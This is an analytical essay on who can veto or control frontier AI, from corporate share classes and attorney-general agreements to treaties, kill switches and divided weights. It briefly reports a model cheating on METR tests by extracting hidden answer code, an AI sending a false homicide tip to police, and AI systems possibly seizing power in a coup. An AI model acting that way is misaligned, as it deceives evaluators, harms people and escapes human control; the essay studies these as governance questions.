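The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months. The trustees therefore have more room to accept a costly delay next year than they would if the company were about to run out of money. Its later commitments are much larger and depend on continued growth.

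### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares. More important for control, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. If OpenAI issued 10 percent more shares to the public, the Foundation's holding would fall to about 23.6 percent, but its power to appoint directors would not change.

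OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the reorganisation, because both supervise charitable assets. The terms it agreed with them included these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
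- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The second term is a veto over a named decision, which Anthropic's Class T share does not carry. The Foundation's appointment power is also wider, because it covers the whole board. The weak point was the Foundation's lack of independence from the company. When the deal took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two who did not. Directors who have approved a business plan on the company's board are unlikely to reject it on the Foundation's.

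The attorneys general act as guarantors because they can go to court if the Foundation or the company breaks the terms, but they can also agree to change those terms. A critic interviewed by Fortune predicted that OpenAI might ask them to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. A public offering is a likely time for such a request, because investors can then put a price on each restriction and the company has a direct reason to ask for its removal.

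Fortune also describes a paper which argues that Anthropic's structure is the better model, but that Anthropic has not resolved the tension between mission and money either. The two companies give the final decision to different people. Before Anthropic listed, a large enough group of its investors could end the trust. At OpenAI, two elected officials can hold the company to its terms or release it from them. Officials have less to gain financially than investors, but they may lose interest in the agreement or lose office to someone who never supported it.

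### Giving the public a stake

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public a 50 percent stake in AI companies, while OpenAI has suggested a 5 percent stake. The public's control would depend on the votes attached to the shares, not on the percentage it owned.

Anthropic's structure shows how large the difference can be. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. In the table, we assume that the public owned some percentage of that value and the same percentage of the Class A shares, and that the special classes were unchanged.

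| Public stake | Value at $83 a share | Share of general votes | Directors it could elect alone | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $55 billion | 2.5 percent | None | None |
| 50 percent | $550 billion | 25 percent | None | None |

The public would share in the profits, but the founders would still win every ordinary vote and the trust would still choose four directors. In a company with one vote per share, a 50 percent stake could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one, and a 5 percent stake could not block anything.

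A profit stake may still be valuable if the main fear is that AI will concentrate wealth, because it pays the public even when the public's representatives lose every vote. It does not reduce the risk from an unsafe model, and it could make the government more reluctant to delay one, since a delay would lower the value of its shares. A later majority in Congress could also easily reverse a public stake created by ordinary law, either by repealing the law or by selling the shares, whereas amending a company's charter may require the consent of the shareholder whose rights would be reduced.

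### Who can enforce the promises

Delaware law limits who can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2 percent of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A medium-sized investment fund could therefore sue, but a person harmed by the company's AI could not bring this type of claim without owning stock. Even a qualified stockholder faces a difficult case, because courts generally accept a balance struck by informed directors with no personal interest in the decision.

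| Arrangement | Holder | Scope | How it can change or end | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel golden share | US president, later two departments | Listed decisions, including plant closures | The government can waive it | The government, but not the workers |
| Anthropic's Class T | The trust | Electing four of seven directors | By the founders and employees together, if Mowshowitz is right | The trust, if someone denies its right to elect |
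| Anthropic's Class F | Seven founders, by majority | General votes | Reportedly ends when fewer than three founders keep enough shares | Founder LLC, if the company refuses its vote |
| OpenAI Foundation's powers | The nonprofit's board | Electing all directors and stopping releases | New terms with the attorneys general | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
| Public stake | The state | Profits, and votes if the law grants them | A later law or a sale | The state, as a stockholder |

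Most of the people these arrangements are meant to protect do not appear in the last column. In Bosnia and Belgium, the weaker party's own representatives can start the procedure. At Anthropic the public cannot do so, and at OpenAI it has to persuade an attorney general to act.

### The investors' objection

Investors complain that these structures give them no say in the companies they fund. Anthropic acknowledges much of this in its prospectus. It warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, that the votes of the trust and the founders do not depend on how much of the company they own, and that the structure could make it harder to take over the company or remove directors (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, summarising a CNBC report). If the founders manage the company badly, ordinary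 stockholders can sell their shares but cannot vote the founders out.

Anthropic replies that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Buyers also knew the terms. They paid $83 a share and then bid the price up to $111.50 when trading opened, so they were willing to accept weak voting rights at those prices, though they might have paid more for shares with full control.

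The objection is stronger against Class F than against Class T, because the trustees have no financial interest and only one narrow power. The founders have a majority of the general votes and together own shares worth about $140 billion at the offer price. Their control protects the mission from investors only while they care more about the mission than about the value of those shares.

### The public-control objection

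Critics object on democratic grounds that the structure moves power from investors to an equally small group. No voter chose the seven founders or the five trustees, whose decisions about advanced AI could affect everyone. The Sanders bill is based on the same concern. Protos makes a similar point about small investors, who must take the founders' stewardship "on faith" because they cannot vote to change it.

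Amodei answered some of these worries on the day of the listing by promising that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He also argued that the money from the offering strengthened the company's resolve. This is reassuring to someone who fears commercial pressure, but someone who wants elected governments to control AI would see a company that can resist political pressure as part of the problem.

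OpenAI replies that its nonprofit remains in control and that the attorneys general of two states have accepted the terms. This agreement gives public officials a role, but only in enforcing what those states and the company agreed to, and people in other states and countries have no part in it.

Giving a government the special share would meet the demand for public control, but the government would then hold the power that the share was supposed to restrain. U.S. Steel's workers gained from such an arrangement in 2025, but an AI company's critics, or its users abroad, might not if the government wanted the company's most powerful models for itself.

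## Giving states and publics a veto over frontier AI

Most people whom an AI company's decisions could harm have no special share in it, and many live outside the country that regulates it. Several proposals would give some of them, or their governments, a veto over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). The table sorts these proposals by who would hold the veto, and also includes one veto that a government has already used.

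| Holder | Example | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| One government | The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 | The US government alone |
| A few allied states | A joint AI project with nine founding members | The US alone, or any four founders |
| Nearly all states | A treaty limiting how large a model anyone may train | The US or China alone, but no other member |
| Shareholders worldwide | AI companies that sell shares in many countries | Whoever collects enough votes |
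| A public | A referendum on superintelligence | A majority of voters, if the law makes the result binding |
| Staff and affected communities | A university committee on military use | Five of eight members |

### A power that governments already have

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying required the company to disable both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern.

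The concern was apparently a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The government let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

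The administration could therefore take a frontier model off the market in a day, although Congress had not created a licensing system for AI. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because it relied on no formal tests or agreed threshold and came after the release. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in law, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Ten days before the order, President Trump had created a voluntary procedure for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. By contrast, the Belgian golden shares that the European Court of Justice accepted in 2002 had a narrow purpose, a time limit and court review.

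People outside the United States had no part in the decision, although they were the ones the order named. Another government can ban a model from its own market, but it cannot stop an American company from training one unless it has an agreement with the United States or controls something the United States cannot do without.

### Nine founders and a majority shareholder

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes such an agreement. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would develop it jointly with eight other founding members. Four already share intelligence with the US (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).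 All nine countries would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought modelled the plan on Intelsat and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Votes follow each member's share of the equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models | 10% | Unclear |
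| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | States yes, companies no |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US can always make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). They include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what basic goals and limits to give it.

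How far the two-thirds vote restrains the US depends on who else votes. The next table works through three assumptions.

| Assumption | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the founders vote | 67 | 78% | None |
| States in good standing also vote, and companies have bought all 23 points on sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| All 100 points carry votes | 100 | 52% | About 15 |

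The US needs other countries' votes only if the total is above 78. In the last row, the eight other founders have exactly 15 points between them, so the US could just reach two thirds if all of them voted with it. If one with an average holding refused, the US would have to find the missing votes elsewhere. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, so the more companies invest, the fewer governments the US has to persuade.

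The founders' count is the more dependable limit. The US needs the support of five of the other eight founders to pass a major decision, so any four can block one. The four chip-making countries could do this together, as could the four intelligence partners, but neither group could do it alone if one member sided with the US. If all four intelligence partners sided with the US, it would need only one of the chip-making countries.

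When only the founders vote, the Banzhaf index gives the US 25 percent of the power over major decisions and each of the others about 9 percent. The US also has a complete veto, because the other holders can never reach half the votes without it.

Forethought's summary of the plan requires a minimum number of founders to agree to major decisions, but its draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, if only the founders voted, the US could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Restoring the minimum would help, but six founders, including the US, could still remove it by amendment if they had enough votes.

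The list of major decisions also leaves out training a larger model. A policy on scaling up development safely would need two thirds of the votes, and the smaller founders could try to get limits on training into it. Without such limits, they might be able to stop the project from deploying a dangerous model but not from building it. Some may not sit on the board, which is for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. The eight would have 1.9 percent each on average, so a small country such as New Zealand could fall below the threshold.

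Forethought gives several reasons for the US to accept these limits. Other countries would share the costs, supply researchers and give the project priority access to advanced chips. If the US refused, they could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close. It adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan would still leave the US in control of most of what happened. That control also limits what the other founders get.

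The treaty would be interim, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members accepted a similar promise when they expected their bargaining position to improve. The smaller founders of an AGI project have less reason to expect theirs to improve, which is partly why Forethought also proposes physical safeguards such as kill switches in the data centres.

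### A project without the United States

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized economies build their own frontier models. They call them "AI bridge powers" because these countries have researchers, data and computing capacity but not enough money or hardware to keep up alone. The US has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, compared with about $0.5 billion in 2025.

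The blueprint sets no voting rule and gives no member a veto. It calls for rapid decisions, oversight by the member states and managers who are free to run the project day to day, and it leaves the rest to the founding members. The aim is to avoid the long searches for consensus that slowed some earlier international projects. But a small member that joins to escape dependence on Washington could come to depend on Paris or Berlin instead, and it would need a say in decisions such as who may use the models.

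The partnership also could not block an American or Chinese release. Its members would gain a model that neither government could switch off, and a stronger position in negotiations over international rules. They would still depend on the United States at first, because the project would run mainly on chips that US companies sell. The June order covered models, but the US government could also restrict chip sales to the partnership.

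### A ban that two governments could keep in place

A treaty can also limit AI development instead of sharing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would postpone AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, perhaps for decades, because they fear such AI could cause human extinction.

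The limits depend on how many calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, a developer uses to train a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from inspectors representing the US and China, who would both be present at the training site.
- Above 10²⁴, members would ban training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴.

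An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would govern the treaty. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body or refuse any medium-sized training run in any member state. If they disagreed, the existing rules would continue, so neither could lift the ban without the other.

For people who fear superintelligence, this is a better default than one that lets development resume, but the same rule makes the ban hard to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year, and after two years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ does now. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would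 lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The treaty would also restrict research into better methods, and the limits would depend heavily on that restriction working.

The treaty is intended for nearly every country to join, but most would have no veto. The Council could invite other states to its debates or expand its membership. The stated reasons for keeping the Council small are that it reflects who leads in AI and that fewer members can adapt the rules faster. For everyone else, the treaty guarantees a ban only until the US and China agree to end it.

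### Shareholders and voters

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares, which would give shareholders power across borders without a treaty. The plan relies largely on existing company law, so it could start sooner than a new international organisation. But voting power would depend on the size of a shareholding, so a foreign government with a small one would have no veto. The company's home government would still regulate it and could issue an order like the one in June 2026.

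In October 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement specified no procedure for measuring public support and no body to enforce the ban, so it did not itself give anyone a veto.

If a government put superintelligence to a public vote, the result could depend on which side needed a majority. Suppose 45 percent of all voters want to allow superintelligence, 35 percent want to forbid it and 20 percent are undecided. Neither side has the support of more than half of all voters, so an existing ban stays if permission requires that much support, and development continues if a ban requires it.

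Citizens' assemblies and referendums are two ways to find out what the public wants:

- A citizens' assembly brings together a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence and make recommendations. It normally has only an advisory role, so a government can ignore it. A law could forbid a release until an assembly approved it, but a few hundred people would then hold the veto.
- A referendum can bind a government if the constitution or a law says so. In Cyprus in 2004, each community could block the UN's peace plan in its own vote, and the Greek Cypriots did.

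A binding referendum suits a single large decision, such as joining an AGI project, better than a series of model releases. Requiring a yes vote in every member state would make approval difficult. If nine electorates each had an independent 90 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of all nine doing so would be 39 percent. A single world vote would avoid this problem but give small countries little influence over the result. In either case, voters in a country outside the agreement could not stop development elsewhere.

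### A committee on military use

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a veto within the universities and other institutions that produce AI research, out of concern about military use and abusive surveillance. They argue that ethics reviews record such risks but give nobody the authority to act on them. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication.

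Their sample charter for a university works as follows:

1. Any committee member, any member of the faculty or an outside community representative can start a case.
2. The committee has 30 days to decide. Its eight members are three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer.
3. Five votes are enough to block the transfer or deployment. The committee publishes its decision.
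4. The researchers can appeal to a separate board, which can reverse the decision for errors of procedure or fact.
5. The committee reviews every veto once a year.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that the communities most exposed to military AI should hold the veto directly, but the charter gives them only two representatives, who would need three more votes to block anything. If the other six members opposed a veto, the communities would be no safer than before. A double majority, requiring both community representatives to agree before a project went ahead, would come closer to this goal but would also be easier to abuse.

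The paper compares the committee to the review boards that must approve medical research on human subjects. Those boards can stop a study before it begins, but they have no power over how others use the published results, and controlling that use is the problem Sahoo and colleagues want to solve. Their mathematical model does not establish that a veto would solve it either. With their default numbers, adding a veto raises the share of responsibilities that a chain of six organisations enforces from 13 percent to 100 percent, but only because the model assumes that everyone obeys the veto.

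Staff at AI companies could use a similar committee, but the sample charter is for universities. OpenAI's employees had influence in the 2023 dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal mainly because the company needed them, not because its rules gave them a vote.

### Speed, excluded states and hold-up

One objection is that vetoes are too slow. Sahoo and colleagues reply that a review of 30 to 60 days is short compared with research that takes years. Their argument is reasonable for a university, but less so for a company selling a frontier model. According to NDTV Profit, losing its models for less than three weeks was costly for Anthropic, and critics said the delay helped Chinese developers catch up.

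Forethought answers the same objection by proposing a large project. If its training runs were three to ten times bigger than they would otherwise be, the project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to pause for months. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought would accept in exchange for more control over how AGI is developed. The plan is also quick because the US can make most decisions alone, but that gives the other founders less protection.

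States outside these agreements can object that a few governments would decide for everyone. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that the realistic alternative may be one country making all the decisions. It leaves China out as a founder because it expects the US to refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later.

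States in good standing would get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. However, members would decide by a major vote which states were in good standing. If six founders including the US supported excluding a state and had the necessary votes, that state could lose all these benefits and could not block the decision.

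A veto holder can also demand an unrelated concession in return for consent, which is called hold-up. Forethought limits this by requiring agreement from six of the nine founders, so no single country except the US can block a major decision. It prefers this to a project led by the United Nations, which could stall in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues accept more risk of hold-up, because either the US or China can block a change. For example, China could refuse to tighten the limit on training until the US relaxed its controls on chip exports. The existing ban would continue during the dispute, but the limit would protect people less the longer it went without the tightening it needed.

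A government could use a safety veto to punish critics or suppress inconvenient research. Sahoo and colleagues accept this risk and would reduce it with a short list of grounds for a veto, published reasons, appeals and outside observers. The US order of June 2026 gives some support to both the objection and the reply. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the administration was worried about safety or wanted to hurt Anthropic, because the two were already in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Published grounds and an independent review would have made the administration's motive easier to judge.

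## Testing an AI veto against a developer or state that becomes dominant

States and companies will find it easiest to agree on a veto over frontier AI while they need one another, because one has the leading developer and others have chip factories, researchers or money. The veto becomes harder to maintain once one developer or state gains so large a lead that it could carry on without the rest. As in the five-round example, the veto then holds only if the leader would lose more than it gained by overriding it. But the gain is likely to grow with the lead, while the other parties become less able to punish the leader.

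A company with such a lead is still subject to a government, as the US order of June 2026 showed. If the leader is a state, or a company that its government supports, no higher authority can stop it. A veto can then deter the leader only if overriding it would put at risk something the leader still needs.

### What the leader would still need

Forethought proposed physical safeguards for its nine-member project in case the United States created AGI and then took full control of the data centres. Half of the computing power would be on US territory and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to unlock them.

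If the US broke away, it would lose at least the half of the computing hosted elsewhere. This loss would be serious but might not last long. If better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, they would make up for losing half in less than eight months. It could take longer, because finding better methods also uses computing.

Forethought does not settle whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If one could, any founding government could halt the project to extract an unrelated concession. If several had to act together, the leader's closest ally could refuse. Either way, at least one government would have to decide to shut down a system that all the members may by then rely on, and do so before the leader controls the sites.

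Dividing the weights reverses the default, because a model stays locked until six founders agree. Four can therefore block its use by doing nothing. But this protects only models whose weights the project has already divided. A leader with enough people and computing power can train another model, and the locked one loses value as it ages. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only if this is technically feasible, and its draft treaty includes neither the divided weights nor the kill switches.

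Control of chip-making equipment could matter for longer. The Netherlands could stop selling the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold other supplies. Chips that the leader has already installed would keep working, so an embargo would hurt a leader much more if it still needed to expand than if it had enough chips. Suppliers keep more leverage if they deliver in small batches. These countries would also need help from Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips.

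Courts depend on other people to carry out their orders. A court can fine a company or cancel its contracts if banks, officials and business partners comply. A foreign court can do much less to a state, though it can freeze the state's assets abroad.

Staff may refuse to work on a project that has broken its promises. How much this would hurt the project depends on how far AI can replace them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people still controlled the research in October 2026 but that fully autonomous work might soon play a larger part. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. These figures come from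 informal polls and interviews, so they may be far too high. But if they are even partly right, a company could carry on with far fewer staff.

| Backing | Who must still cooperate | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Host governments and site operators | Months, until the leader replaces the computing or needs less of it |
| Shared shut-off powers | The governments that hold them and the people at the sites | Until the leader controls the sites |
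| Divided weights | Enough founders to unlock them | Until the leader trains a comparable model |
| Chip-making equipment | Supplier governments and companies | Possibly years, if the leader has to expand |
| Courts | Officials, banks and business partners | As long as they obey judgments |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Until AI can do their work |

### When nobody is left to refuse

Work on AI-enabled coups extends the last row of the table to the whole state. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls, and Weingast's account of self-enforcing limits relies on this. A leader whose AI systems did all this work would no longer depend on people who could refuse. The other parties might still have a valid veto and even a court ruling in their favour, but no one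 could enforce either by withholding help from the leader.

Such a leader could begin with legal steps. A government could replace clerks with AI, then analysts, then drone pilots, each time to save money, without breaking any agreement. By the time it overrode a veto, the people who might have resisted would already have lost their jobs.

The argument is strongest if AI can do nearly everything, including physical work. If a leader has replaced programmers but not power-station crews or chip technicians, those workers can still strike. The argument is therefore weaker while supply chains depend on other countries or on human workers, although a leader with large stockpiles could wait out an embargo.

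A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that the leader would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use people to keep them in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take power for themselves. This risk should worry a cautious leader, but it will not deter one who is confident, rightly or wrongly, that the systems are loyal.

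The parties could also limit the AI systems themselves while they still have a say in training them. Forethought's draft treaty lets members constrain the values that developers give the AI, for example by forbidding loyalty to any single country or person. If such a rule worked, the systems would refuse to help with a coup even after they had replaced the people who might have refused. The other members would need to be able to check that the rule was in place and that the leader had not removed it through later training. A law could also reserve certain police and military posts for people, but it would offer little lasting protection against a government that could repeal it.

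Rivals also restrain a leading developer. If several are only months behind, a leader that breaks its promises may lose customers, staff and allies to them before it can secure its position. How long this restraint lasts depends on whether leads tend to grow.

### Delay compared with the pace of AI

Researchers often measure AI progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's tests are the best-known source. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used a stricter success rate of 80 percent, both estimated that task length was doubling about every four months. The average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

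The table shows how much task length would grow during delays of different lengths.

| Delay | Example | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Belgium's alarm bell | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | The longer review that Sahoo and colleagues discuss | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 120 days | Belgium's conflict-of-interest procedure | 2 times | 1.5 times |
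| One year | A slow court case | 8 times | 3.3 times |

A 60-day referral therefore lasts about half a doubling time at the faster rate. Its effect depends on who has to wait. If the developer can keep training while reviewers study a finished model, it may already have a much better one by the time they decide. If the developer has to stop but its rivals do not, a four-month lead shrinks to two months. If everyone has to wait, the lead stays the same and the only loss is that users get the benefits later.

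These figures are rough. The tests are mostly software tasks whose results a program can check, and doubling the length of those tasks does not double a developer's power over other parties. The measure has also become less reliable as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured task length depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating attempts.

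In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than the tests imply. He also finds that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. He used little data from Anthropic, which had published less detail. METR found that scores at Anthropic on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

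Acceleration inside one company could also change how much protection rivals offer. Suppose a leader is one doubling ahead of its rival. If both double every four months, the lead is still one doubling after a year. But if the leader's doubling time falls to two months, it gains six doublings in that year to the rival's three, and its lead grows to four. The rival would then need 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader had at the end of the year. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether any company's lead is growing this way.

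Outsiders may also find out late. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Speeding up other developers is a reasonable safety concern, but the same secrecy would help a leader keep its lead and make it harder for a veto holder to know when to act.

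### Anthropic's promise to pause

Two voluntary commitments show what happened in 2026 when no outsider held a veto. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out safeguards for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this unconditional promise on 24 February 2026.

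Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company probably could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

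In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky's view has some force, because a promise a company cannot keep protects nobody. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and people who relied on the promise had no say in its removal.

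The policy still contains a promise for the hard case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk. It will do so "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." A promise that applies when a company is dominant is well aimed, since a leader can afford to wait. But Anthropic decides whether it has a lead and how large that lead is. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent it does not need. (Since April the Trust has had to approve the choice of external reviewers.)

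The definition of "highly capable" matters too. Anthropic's test is met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. It revised this test in April and again in July, saying that it had been difficult to define. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just under a doubling, and its likely range includes values above and below two. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

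### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. None of these gives an outsider the power to stop a model. The accord also lets each company choose its auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

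The signatories reasoned that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds public trust. They added that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the audits and reviews should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

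At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That is four months after the signing, enough time for one doubling at the faster rate.

The government may intervene more than the accord suggests. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the administration's AI task force declared that reporting such incidents and remedying the harm was "not optional". The declaration gives the companies a reason to keep that part of their promises, but it offers less reassurance to people who fear that the government itself will use a company's lead in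 AI.

### Assessing an invented agreement

Suppose five states, A to E, agree to develop frontier AI together. A has the leading developer, B supplies chip-making equipment, and all five host data centres. Training a model above an agreed size, or releasing one, needs four of the five votes. Any member can demand a 60-day review of a training run. The run continues during the review but needs four votes to continue after it. The agreement has no end date.

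The voting rules are sound. Any two members can block, so A needs the support of at least three partners, and no single member can block the other four. The veto covers training as well as release, which prevents A from building a dangerous model first and bargaining afterwards. If the members disagree after the review, the run stops. It is still unclear whether A would obey.

The next table gives invented values for what A would lose and gain by overriding the veto, assuming the partners respond as strongly as they can.

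| | When A's lead opens | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in partner states | 40 | 20 |
| Chip-making equipment | 30 | 25 |
| Divided weights | 20 | 5 |
| Staff who would leave | 25 | 15 |
| Courts and lost markets | 15 | 10 |
| Total cost of an override | 130 | 75 |
| Gain from an override | 60 | 100 |

At first A would lose 70 by overriding the veto. If the values change steadily through the year, the gain from overriding exceeds the cost after about 269 days. A would probably comply with a vote to stop its training if the vote came before then. If the values change only while A trains larger models, stopping the training would also keep overriding from becoming more attractive to A.

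The partners have much less than 269 days. The review takes 60 days, and before demanding one they need to know that A has a decisive lead. If finding out takes 11 weeks, as METR's assessment at Anthropic did, the two steps take 137 days, so the partners have to start checking within 132 days of the lead's opening.

The partners also have to convince A that they will act. B would lose its best customer by cutting off equipment, and other members might prefer to keep using A's models. If A thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that the partners will respond, its expected loss at the start falls from 130 to 91. An override then becomes worthwhile after 144 days, which leaves the partners one week to begin their assessment.

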